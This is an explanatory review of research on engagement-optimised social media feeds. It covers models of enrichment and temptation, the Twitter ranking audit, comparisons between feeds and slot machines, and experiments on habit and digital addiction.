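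The mixed selection might lose a few clicks from people who would have preferred the second popular video. But the company also learns from users' choices who likes the niche subject, so it can soon give those users more of it and go back to showing everyone else two popular videos. The loss of engagement is small and temporary, but a company that looks only at the next click will never accept it. The benefit may also not show up in the metrics, because a click on a video that delights someone counts the same as a click on one they find merely all right.

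It may seem that the company should simply recommend whatever is most worthwhile, but *Lawrence of Arabia* shows the problem with that. Anwar and colleagues give each item two properties: enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. A user chooses the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The user can always choose something outside the platform. In this invented example, λ is 0.25.

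| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside option: online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Outside option: exam revision | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |

If the alternative is gambling, recommending the documentary backfires, because the user ignores it and gambles. Recommending the cat video keeps them off the gambling site, and recommending the science show is better still. But if the platform offers both the science show and the cat video, the user picks the cat video and loses 5 points of enrichment. In a conventional model an extra recommendation can only help, but here it harms the user.

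Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full information should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. If a student's alternative is exam revision, the best recommendation is a dull documentary, because the student will turn it down and go back to work. The platform must therefore sometimes give up a visit, which few companies would do willingly.

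They tested the rule in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, where it beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, pure temptation and pure enrichment. Recommending by clicks also beat recommending by enrichment alone when the alternatives outside the platform were tempting but poor. A further test used real data from MovieLens, a database of 32 million film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate users' choices and assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment. The test therefore shows what would happen if people behaved as the model describes, but not whether they do. The model also suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than X or Instagram, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

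Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a measure that companies already have. The four researchers, who worked at Meta, suggest inferring value from when people come back. A moreish session may bring someone back within hours, but they expect the effect to fade quickly, whereas a useful session should make people more likely to return for much longer. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at any moment is a constant μ plus a contribution from every past visit:

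contribution = a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here *s* is the time since that visit, a₁ depends on how moreish the session was and a₂ on how useful it was. The decay rate β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of moreishness fades sooner. In their simulations, the researchers set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1, so after one unit of time the moreish part has dropped to about 2 per cent of its original strength and the useful part to 37 per cent.

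Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can tell both parts apart given data on enough visits, but not from session lengths. One condition is that what the platform shows a user must not depend on when they visited before. Feeds that update based on a user's recent activity, such as X's, seem to violate this condition. The researchers tested the method only on data generated by their own model.

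The larger weakness is that the mathematics only separates a fast-fading influence from a slow-fading one. The researchers assume that the slow one is utility, and they acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, so the method could count a lasting habit as a benefit.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

These models show how engagement and value could diverge. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed,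 which a feed sorted by time would have shown.

Participants then rated the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant, any hostility to their political opponents, and how the tweet affected their view of each side. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

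The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
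| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that a random tweet from the ranked feed is angrier than a random tweet from the other feed about 63 per cent of the time. A difference of 0.06 corresponds to about 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and gave broadly similar results for the tweeters' emotions and the tweets' politics.

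Both sides can find support in these results. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. If time spent closely tracked what people want, users should have clearly preferred the ranked feed's tweets to those in a simple list of the latest posts. Their preference was only slight, and they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less. A defender of the ranking can answer that people spent more time on the site and, overall, got slightly more of what they said they wanted, which is roughly what revealed preference predicts.

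The audit also does not test the central prediction of the Kleinberg model, because participants reported which tweets they wanted, not when they wanted to stop. Someone might be glad to see each of a hundred tweets and still regret reading all of them. Experiments that directly measure self-control problems are more relevant to that prediction.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets available. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and they made readers happier.

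But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side, and almost all of the fall in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People seem to want, on reflection, to hear less from those they disagree with. A feed that respected those wishes might serve each user better and still be worse for public debate.

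Many tweets had the same score, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side. These rankings were exploratory, and each drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. A platform with millions of posts could perhaps find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

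The study has other limits. It captured one moment on one platform, whose owner has since changed the ranking repeatedly. Its participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that a recommender system first showed them. And the effects on readers' views may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political sides.

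There is also a more general reason to doubt survey answers. When people are asked to judge their own viewing, they may mark down harmless fun because it sounds unworthy. A feed based on those answers could end up with so little fun in it that people stopped using it.

### Would aiming for loyalty close the gap?

Sceptics can accept that session length is a poor measure and still trust companies to correct it. A platform earns money from its users for years, so it has good reason to care whether they come back next month. If overuse or bad recommendations drive people away, a company that optimises long-term retention will avoid both, even without a theory of the divided self.

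*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who visit less often when recommendations are poor and whose interest declines with heavy use. Under these assumptions, a company seeking the most long-run engagement may gain by telling people to take a break.

The Kleinberg model can show how far this pressure goes. Suppose the feed in the first example, where *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, has 100 potential users. Half have an outside option worth 1, as before. The other half have one worth 1.4, and they quit once moreishness passes about 0.42. If the company raises moreishness to 0.833, it keeps only the first half, who consume 15 items each, 750 in total. If it stops at 0.42, it keeps everyone at about 10.7 items each, 1,070 in total. A company that counts all its potential users will choose the lower setting, and the first group's utility will be about 4.3 instead of zero.

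Now suppose that only ten of the 100 have the better option. At the higher setting the company loses those ten, but the remaining 90 consume 1,350 items, so it does better by letting the ten go. Everyone who stays gets nothing from the feed. The need to retain users therefore protects them only when enough of them would leave. Complacent users, and people whose friends all use the same app, will tolerate a lot before leaving.

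The audit of Twitter offers some indirect evidence. Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people should return to what makes them feel good. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers of the ranked feed reported more happiness, but also more of all three negative emotions, and anger rose most. This counts against the idea that testing for retention had already fixed the problem at Twitter by 2023. But it is weak evidence against retention as a target, because the audit did not establish how much weight Twitter gave retention, and people can value reading something that makes them angry or sad.

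A direct test would randomly assign people to feeds tuned either for retention or for activity within a session, keep them there for a year, and compare how satisfied they are and how many want to use the app less. Companies could run this test with tools they already have. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to let users add breaks to their own feeds and count how many do. If that number grows as the company tunes the feed for engagement, the extra engagement is probably leaving users worse off.

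## How much is a feed like a slot machine?

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues represent moreishness as a number without explaining what makes some content moreish. Critics of engagement optimisation look for the explanation in gambling machines, whose makers have spent decades learning how to keep people playing. Most of these comparisons draw on *Addiction by Design* (2012), in which the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes the machines, their designers and their players in Las Vegas.

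### How a slot machine holds a player

Casinos once treated slot machines as a sideline. The machines stood in hallways and near lifts, often without stools, and occupied the companions of people playing blackjack or craps. By the late 1990s they earned twice as much as all the table games together. In 2003 the head of the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's lobby group, estimated that machines brought in over 85 per cent of the industry's profits.

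By then the machines had changed. Players used to pull a lever to spin physical reels. Now they press a button, a random number generator picks a number, and software translates it into symbols on a screen. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's detailed account of Schüll's book, describes how designers used the freedom this gave them.

They made play three to four times faster. Bally, a big manufacturer, aimed for 3.5 seconds a game, or just over 1,000 games an hour. A player who bets 50 cents a game stakes about $514 an hour. If the machine keeps 10 per cent on average (an invented figure), the player loses about $51 an hour, even though no single bet seems expensive.

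Designers also control how often players seem to come close to winning. On a physical reel with 22 symbols, each symbol should stop on the winning line about once in 22 spins. Software can give the symbols unequal chances, a technique known as reel mapping. Suppose the software draws a number from 1 to 64 and assigns one number to the jackpot symbol and six to each of its two neighbours. The jackpot symbol then stops just above or below the line twelve times for every time it stops on the line. With three reels, a player judging by the visible symbols would expect a jackpot about once in 10,600 spins (22 × 22 × 22), but Astral Codex Ten reports that a digital machine can lengthen the odds to one in 20 million or more.

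Many machines also accept bets on 50 or more lines at once. Someone who bets a cent on each of 50 lines and wins 20 cents has lost 30 cents, but the machine still flashes its lights and plays its winning sounds. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, the philosopher Manuali (2025) cites evidence that players' bodies react to such losses much as they do to real wins, and that players later overestimate how often they won.

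The heaviest players told Schüll that they were not chasing wins. Mollie, a hotel worker who spent entire pay cheques on video poker in two-day binges, said she played to stay in the "machine zone", an absorbed state in which nothing else mattered. The industry calls what such players want "time-on-device". In MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, Schüll describes a gambler who felt irritated when she won, because she had to wait while the machine counted the jackpot. Others jammed objects into the buttons so that the machine would play by itself.

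There are therefore two explanations of compulsive machine gambling. People may keep playing because the wins are unpredictable, or because a fast, unbroken rhythm shuts out the rest of their lives, in which case wins matter mainly because they pay for more time. Both could be true at different stages, since Mollie said that winning had excited her at first. A feed in which every item was equally good would lose some of its hold if unpredictability keeps people scrolling, but it might hold them even longer if the rhythm does.

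### What unpredictable rewards do to animals

The argument that unpredictable rewards encourage repeated behaviour comes from laboratory experiments, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner put rats in boxes with a lever that released food. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a rat earns a pellet after a set number of presses. On a variable-ratio schedule, that number changes unpredictably. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling of the classic comparison, rats that got one pellet per press pressed when they were hungry, while rats that got none, one or many kept pressing.

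Researchers still use these schedules. In *Strain-specific changes in nucleus accumbens transcriptome and motivation for palatable food reward*, a study of mice, every press at first earned a drop of milk. The researchers then cut the chance of a reward to one in 5, one in 10 and finally one in 20. They note that such schedules produce high, steady rates of pressing, above those on fixed-ratio schedules.

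Stopping is hard when rewards are random. If each press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a drop of milk, a mouse that has failed 19 times is no closer to its next drop than when it started, so no moment is a better time to give up than any other. Long runs of failure are also normal, because the chance of 60 failures in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the researcher turns the milk off, the mouse therefore has little sign that anything has changed, whereas a mouse used to a reward for every press would notice almost at once.

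On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and extra presses do not bring it sooner. These schedules tend to produce slower pressing. Checking a phone for messages resembles an interval schedule, because checking more often does not make a friend reply sooner. Swiping through a feed is closer to a ratio schedule, because every swipe brings another item.

Unpredictability alone can't explain gambling, though. A lottery is about as unpredictable as a reward can be, yet researchers cited by Manuali place lotteries at the mild end of a scale of intensity, and video slots and video poker at the intense end. Lottery players wait hours or days for a result, while slot players wait seconds. Manuali concludes that uncertain rewards are most powerful when they also come quickly.

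### From casinos to phones

Schüll herself made the comparison as early as 2012, when she told MIT News that everyone has visited the zone and gave the example of "sitting on the train compulsively using our phones". She also pointed out that disordered gambling affects only a small share of the population.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made the idea famous in May 2016 with an essay called "How Technology Hijacks People's Minds". According to Fortune (2016), the essay argued that products from Facebook to Gmail exploit people's need for approval, their sense of obligation and their weakness for slot-machine-like rewards. Harris wrote that when people take out their phones, "we're playing a slot machine to see what notifications we got" (quoted in B&T, *Ex-Googler Attacks Tech World For Hijacking People's Minds*). He said the same of swiping through Instagram, although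 the two activities reward people on different schedules.

Tinder's co-founder Jonathan Badeen has said that behaviourist research on reward schedules inspired the dating app's algorithms, according to *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), a review of how people can cope with online manipulation. His statement is good evidence of what Tinder intended, but not of how well the approach worked or of what other companies do.

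The phrase "attention casino" first appeared in a 2019 Medium essay about TikTok, according to Holden (2025), in *Is Our Relationship With Tech Turning Life Into One Giant Casino?*. The essay's author noticed that TikTok, like a casino, removes distractions by taking over the whole screen and the speakers, and that it offers an "attention jackpot" of sudden fame. Holden, a columnist for VICE, thinks the phrase should apply to far more than TikTok, including work and politics. That makes the comparison more striking but much harder to test. The jackpot in the original essay went to people who posted videos, whose audiences vary enormously from one video to the next, but it is less obvious what a viewer could win.

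Schüll set out her own version in April 2026, after a lawyer in a Californian trial had accused Meta and Google of designing their apps to behave like "digital casinos". In Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026), she names four features that apps share with video slots and that lead to overuse in combination:

- Solitude removes the social cues that tell people to stop.
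- Bottomlessness means that there is always another game or video, so nobody feels finished.
- Speed gives people such quick feedback that they feel merged with the screen.
- Teasing gives people something close to what they want, so they expect to get it soon.

Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, explains the last of these in the same report. He says an app works out what a user hopes to see, withholds it, shows something close and then, a few clicks later, something closer.

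Manuali also lists four features: numerical scores, uncertain rewards, quick rewards, and eye-catching lights and sounds. Only speed clearly appears on both lists, even though Manuali relies heavily on Schüll's book. A slot machine has many features, and people who compare it with a feed can choose the ones that match. The comparison is informative only if there is evidence that a shared feature has the same effect in both.

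### Testing the comparison

| Feature | What the slot machine does | What the feed does | Evidence that the feed version works the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitude | Seats one player at one screen | Usually occupies one person on one phone | Weak: children who use screens alone in their bedrooms have more problems, but the cause is unclear |
| Bottomlessness | Offers another game until the money runs out | Loads another item automatically | Fairly good: turning autoplay off reduced viewing in a randomised experiment |
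| Speed | Finishes a game in about 3.5 seconds | Replaces an item with one swipe | Indirect: mostly inference from gambling research |
| Variable rewards | Pays out at random, with odds that designers set | Mixes good items with dull ones unpredictably | Missing for scrolling; likes influence posting |
| Near misses and teasing | Shows winning symbols just off the line | Shows items close to what the user wants, according to Morrow | Weak: expert opinion, in some tension with published ranking code |
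| Losses disguised as wins | Celebrates payouts smaller than the bet | Perhaps sends exciting alerts about trivial events | Conjecture |
| Machine zone | Absorbs players until they lose track of time | Absorbs some users in a similar way | Suggestive: users' descriptions and theories of flow |

Bottomlessness has the best support, but it isn't unique to gambling, since round-the-clock television has no end either. A randomised experiment with autoplay would matter to a regulator regardless of any comparison with slot machines. The direction of causation is unclear for solitude. Using a screen alone in a bedroom may make it harder to stop, but unhappy children may also retreat to their bedrooms with a phone.

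The argument that speed matters is stronger than it looks in the table, because it compares two forms of gambling, lotteries and slots. Schüll also found in the industry's own research that people who play faster play for longer. She believes fast scrolling has a similar effect. A 15-second video is still slower than a 3.5-second game, though an impatient viewer can skip several videos in 15 seconds.

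Morrow's account of teasing is hard to reconcile with X's published code, which generally puts the highest-scoring posts first. No part of the code picks out the post a user most wants and holds it back. A user could still feel teased, because the predictions are imperfect and the post they would like most may appear tenth by accident. TikTok's ranking may also differ. But slot machine designers deliberately set how often a jackpot symbol stops just off the payline, and Morrow offers no comparable evidence that feeds are designed to tease.

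The machine zone resembles flow, a state of deep absorption in an activity. *Addictive Features of Social Media/Messenger Platforms and Freemium Games* (2019), a theoretical paper, argues that endless scrolling is designed to produce flow and the distorted sense of time that comes with it. But flow normally requires a task that matches a person's skill, and neither scrolling nor playing slots demands skill. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer recognised the zone in their own scrolling and doubted they could name five things they had just seen. Many readers will have had that experience, but scrolling and slots can feel the same for different reasons.

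### What likes do to people who post

The best evidence that social media rewards shape behaviour comes from Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. They analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They compared posting to a rat pressing a lever for food, with likes as the food, and asked whether people posted again sooner when they had been getting more likes.

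The theory behind this prediction weighs two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. In a simplified form:

cost of waiting a time τ between posts = C/τ + R × τ

The best gap between posts, τ, is the square root of *C*/*R*, where *C* is the effort of posting and *R* is the average rate of reward. If *C* is 16 and *R* is 1, the best gap is 4 days, and if *R* rises to 4, it falls to 2 days.

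People behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On Instagram, they waited about 18 per cent less time between posts, or about eight hours less, when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the wait was 8, 16 and 18 per cent shorter. A model that included learning from likes described about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than one that left likes out, so a substantial minority showed little sign of this kind of learning.

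Observational data can't rule out other explanations, such as a holiday that inspires both more posts and better ones. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked for 25 minutes. Each post received a random number of likes, between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce.

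This shows that likes affect posting, but not that unpredictable likes have a special effect. Likes varied equally in both halves of the experiment, and only the average changed. People respond to reward in the same way in settings unlike a slot machine, as when shopkeepers stay open longer because trade is good. The theory also predicts shorter gaps on both ratio and interval schedules, so we can't tell from the results which kind social media resembles.

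A later paper, *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026), found that reward learning and habit together explained the posting of 2,696 Twitter users better than either did alone. Habit here means repeating one's recent pace of posting whatever the reward. The most frequent posters relied more on habit, while younger people and women responded more to likes. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024) similarly found that adolescents on Instagram adjusted to likes faster than adults did, although they posted less often.

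All these findings concern people who post. Someone can scroll for hours without posting or receiving a like. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe scrolling, with the items in the feed as the reward, but they leave that to future research.

### The missing evidence on scrolling

There is no direct evidence that variable rewards keep people scrolling. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, also finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms run a variable-ratio schedule. It accepts that online feedback is intermittent and can sustain motivation, but describing this as a calibrated schedule would require information about platforms' designs that is not public. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* (Ge, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on short videos up to October 2026, calls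 the mechanism "incompletely tested". An unpredictable feed is usually also novel, well chosen and constantly adapting, so it is hard to tell which of these qualities keeps people watching.

Other writers are much more confident. In *Captive Platforms*, Filipek (2025) lists among his findings that infinite scrolling exploits variable-ratio rewards, but he used conceptual analysis and collected no data on the question.

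Companies may not even want variable rewards. A slot machine has to disappoint players most of the time or its owner loses money. Recommender systems don't have this constraint. Engineers train them to make every item as engaging as possible, and the dull items are mostly prediction errors. If the predictions became perfect, every swipe would bring something good, as in the box where each press earned a pellet and rats pressed only when they were hungry. If the variable-ratio theory is right, improving a recommender system could eventually make its feed less compulsive. Companies could avoid this by mixing in dull items, and A/B tests might lead them to do so unintentionally, but that is speculation.

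*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing scrolling. In its first experiment, 95 young adults chose repeatedly whether to make a physical effort in return for time on TikTok or, in a separate session, on Netflix. If TikTok's design creates an unusual craving, people should work harder for it. Participants were about equally willing to work for both, although they enjoyed TikTok less. In a second experiment with 235 people, removing TikTok's colour and sound made it much less pleasant but did not, on average, make people less willing to work for it.

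These results count against the idea that TikTok has an exceptional pull, but they don't settle whether variable rewards matter. The statistical evidence for equal effort in the first experiment was weak. Netflix also has recommendations and autoplay, so it isn't a neutral comparison. The task also measured how much people wanted to start watching, so it didn't test the complaint that people can't stop using feeds.

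A better experiment, which a platform could run in an afternoon, would give two groups the same 100 videos, 20 of them outstanding. One group would get an outstanding video at every fifth position, and the other would get them at random. If the second group watched for longer, unpredictability would be the likely reason, because only the order of the videos would differ.

### Stakes, odds and value

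The most obvious difference is that a feed takes time, while a slot machine takes time and money. Mollie cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. A person who scrolls until three in the morning may do badly at work the next day, but the scrolling does not put them in debt. This seriously weakens the comparison as a claim about how large the harm is.

Gamblers do, however, have to stop when they run out of money. Researchers call playing until nothing is left "playing to extinction". Sharon, a woman in Schüll's book, came home after four days in a casino, found three nickels in her bedroom and drove straight back to lose them. A free feed doesn't use up a user's money, so it lacks even this stopping point.

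A slot machine also has a house edge, the average share of each bet that it keeps. Wins and losses average out over thousands of games, so regular players are almost certain to lose about that share of everything they stake. A feed has no fixed edge. A user can gain more than they lose from it every day for years, but nobody can work out from the feed's software whether a particular person will.

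Feeds also give people things they value apart from the experience of using them, such as news of a friend, a repair tutorial or a new favourite channel. A gambling machine can offer little besides occasional money and the escape Mollie was paying for, whereas much of what people find in a feed remains useful after they close it. This difference and the lack of a house edge are the strongest reasons not to treat the two products alike. Users could therefore lose more from measures to reduce scrolling than gamblers would from measures to reduce machine gambling.

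### Who supplies the revenue

About 1 to 2 per cent of Americans have a gambling disorder, but studies that Schüll cites suggest that this group provides 30 to 60 per cent of the revenue from gambling machines. On those estimates, the industry would lose much of that revenue if these customers recovered.

Feeds probably can't depend on their heaviest users to the same extent, because a day has only 24 hours. Suppose people with a gambling disorder make up 5 per cent of machine players, a higher share than in the general population because many people never play. Suppose also that the average user of a feed spends 50 minutes a day on it. The heaviest 5 per cent of users would then have to average five hours a day to account for 30 per cent of all viewing time, and ten hours a day to account for 60 per cent. Five hours is conceivable, but ten is hard to believe. Gambling losses have no such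 limit, since one gambler can easily lose a thousand times as much in an evening as another.

Time spent is only a rough guide to revenue, because advertisers may pay more to reach a wealthy adult for ten minutes than a teenager for five hours. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a platform that helped its most compulsive users cut down would lose a smaller share of its income than a casino that did the same. Platforms have a stronger incentive to keep every user on for a few extra minutes.

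### A different feed for each person, always within reach

Personalisation strengthens the comparison. Nearly 82 per cent of gamblers who live in Las Vegas belong to casino loyalty clubs, whose cards record how much they play and earn them free meals and rooms. But casinos use these records largely for marketing, and two people who sit down at the same machine play the same game, whereas a feed differs from person to person. If someone has a weakness for arguments about politics or videos of house renovations, the recommender system can find it without anyone at the company knowing. It can also find what a person values most, so personalisation gives a feed more power to help as well as to harm.

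Constant availability strengthens the comparison more straightforwardly. Las Vegas residents can play gambling machines at supermarkets, petrol stations and car washes, and the share who named machines as their favourite form of gambling rose from 30 per cent in 1984 to 78 per cent ten years later. The machines also improved over that period, so convenience can't account for the whole increase. Residents still have to leave the house to reach a machine, whereas a phone is often the last thing its owner touches at night, and its notifications prompt the owner to return the next morning.

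## Are people addicted to feeds, and what happens when they stop?

A person who checks a phone last thing at night and first thing in the morning may have an addiction, a harmless habit or something in between. A habit is behaviour that becomes more likely with repetition. A self-control problem is a gap between how much people use something and how much they want to use it on reflection. Either can exist without the other. For example, someone without a drinking habit may regret how much they drank at a wedding, and most people who brush their teeth every night are glad they do.

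Researchers call use problematic when someone has trouble controlling it and it interferes with sleep, work or relationships. They usually measure it with questionnaires. Clinical addiction is a medical diagnosis for people who struggle to control a behaviour and persist with it despite harm.

Economists use "addiction" more loosely than psychiatrists do. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their research, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) define it as habit formation combined with self-control problems. This definition covers nicotine use, but it might also cover eating a chocolate biscuit every night. An economist could therefore call someone addicted to Instagram even if a psychiatrist, who looks for harm, would not diagnose an addiction.

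### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Mental-health professionals mainly use two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) summarises the current editions. Both recognise gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. The ICD also includes gaming disorder, which covers video games, but the DSM lists it only as a condition for further study. Neither has a diagnosis for addiction to social media or to feeds specifically.

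A condition can exist before it has a formal diagnosis. The DSM moved gambling into its chapter on addictions only in 2013, long after people had begun losing their savings to slot machines. But adding a diagnosis for feeds is difficult because someone may scroll all night due to depression or insomnia, and a new diagnosis could then distract from the illness that needs treatment.

### Why estimates of addiction vary so much

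The number of people who count as addicted depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold. Suppose a questionnaire asks about seven symptoms, and each affects 15 per cent of people independently of the others. Then 68 per cent of people count as addicted if one symptom is enough, but only about 1 per cent do if four are required. Real symptoms tend to occur together, which narrows the range, but it can still be wide. Eken and colleagues report estimates for gaming disorder from 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the criteria and the people surveyed.

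For their experiment, Allcott and colleagues asked participants 16 questions about their phone use, adapted from two established addiction scales. They found that 84 per cent often or always experienced at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41 per cent at least one sign of severe addiction. These thresholds are low, because a single sign is enough to meet them. More than 70 per cent said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, but some may do so only because they use the phone as an alarm clock. Only 19 per cent thought their phone made their life worse.

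The questions were also about phones in general, so we can learn little about feeds from the answers. And people can misjudge themselves. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood have argued that many users mistake a strong habit for an addiction. Dong and colleagues note that researchers have found it easier to show how companies design for engagement than that users are addicted.

### Paying people to use their phones less

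Experiments can avoid some of these problems by observing what people do when they have help to cut down. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants about $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. During that time, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39 per cent. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. This persistence is evidence of habit, because cutting back temporarily made people want to use the apps less afterwards.

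Separately, the researchers gave a random 60 per cent of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. When someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, and most people could not immediately override it. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it, so this is good evidence that many people had a self-control problem and knew it.

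The study's best-known figure is that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes the limits removed, because the researchers used a mathematical model to add the long-run effect of habit. In the model, past use builds up a stock, *s*, which makes further use more attractive:

next period's stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

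Here ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how slowly the habit fades. Temptation makes people use the apps more today, which strengthens the habit and so increases use tomorrow. Removing temptation would reverse this. In simplified terms, an initial cut of 22 minutes would weaken the habit enough to cut another 12, then about 6 more, and so on, until the total cut reached 48 minutes.

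The 22 minutes were therefore measured and the 48 minutes projected. The effect of the limits declined slightly over the 12 weeks, although it might be expected to grow if weaker habits compound in this way. The researchers think the decline may reflect some loss of motivation. But they also assumed that the limits removed all of people's self-control problems. If the limits removed only some, the true figure would be higher.

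In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, feeds do net harm only to users who misjudge what will happen when they open the app. The experiment's control group underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent. Participants were worse at acting on what they knew. They correctly predicted that cutting down would weaken their habit, but those who knew they would later be paid to cut down hardly reduced their use beforehand to make it easier.

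Allcott and colleagues estimate in the brief that overuse costs the average person $4.62 every three weeks, or about 22 cents a day. That is roughly $20 billion a year across 254 million American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to Americans, so people can use a product more than they want to and still be much better off than they would be without it.

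Individual participants differed widely from these averages. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Losing 100 minutes a day adds up to about 600 hours a year. About 42 per cent of those asked about their ideal phone use wanted no change, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

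The results may not apply to feeds today. The participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and they expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. Time in a web browser counted as use, even if the person was reading a recipe. The six apps did not include TikTok.

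### Short video and the economics of addiction

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for addiction in viewing records from short-video platforms. One dataset covered about a million views by 10,000 volunteers, and the other covered 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. They fitted this equation to each viewing session:

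preference for a video = aC − ½bC² + wCT

*C* is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and *T* is a discounted total of earlier viewing in the same session. The researchers call *w* the strength of addiction. If it is positive, earlier viewing makes the current video more appealing. They found a positive *w* in both datasets. Appeal peaked after 6.7 minutes in the first and 4.9 minutes in the second, before viewers began to tire. Data from an online shop showed almost no such pattern.

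The equation doesn't distinguish addiction from growing interest. A reader who enjoys the fifth chapter of a novel more because of the first four would also have a positive *w*. The researchers didn't ask viewers whether they wanted to stop. A session in their data ends after an hour without a video, so the analysis can't detect a habit that builds over weeks. Their measure of preference includes the share of each video that a person watched, so viewing time appears on both sides of the equation, which could produce part of the relationship automatically. They also discounted earlier viewing so steeply that a single video carries about nine tenths of the weight in *T*. The study may tell us something about how sessions unfold, but the data fall well short of showing addiction.

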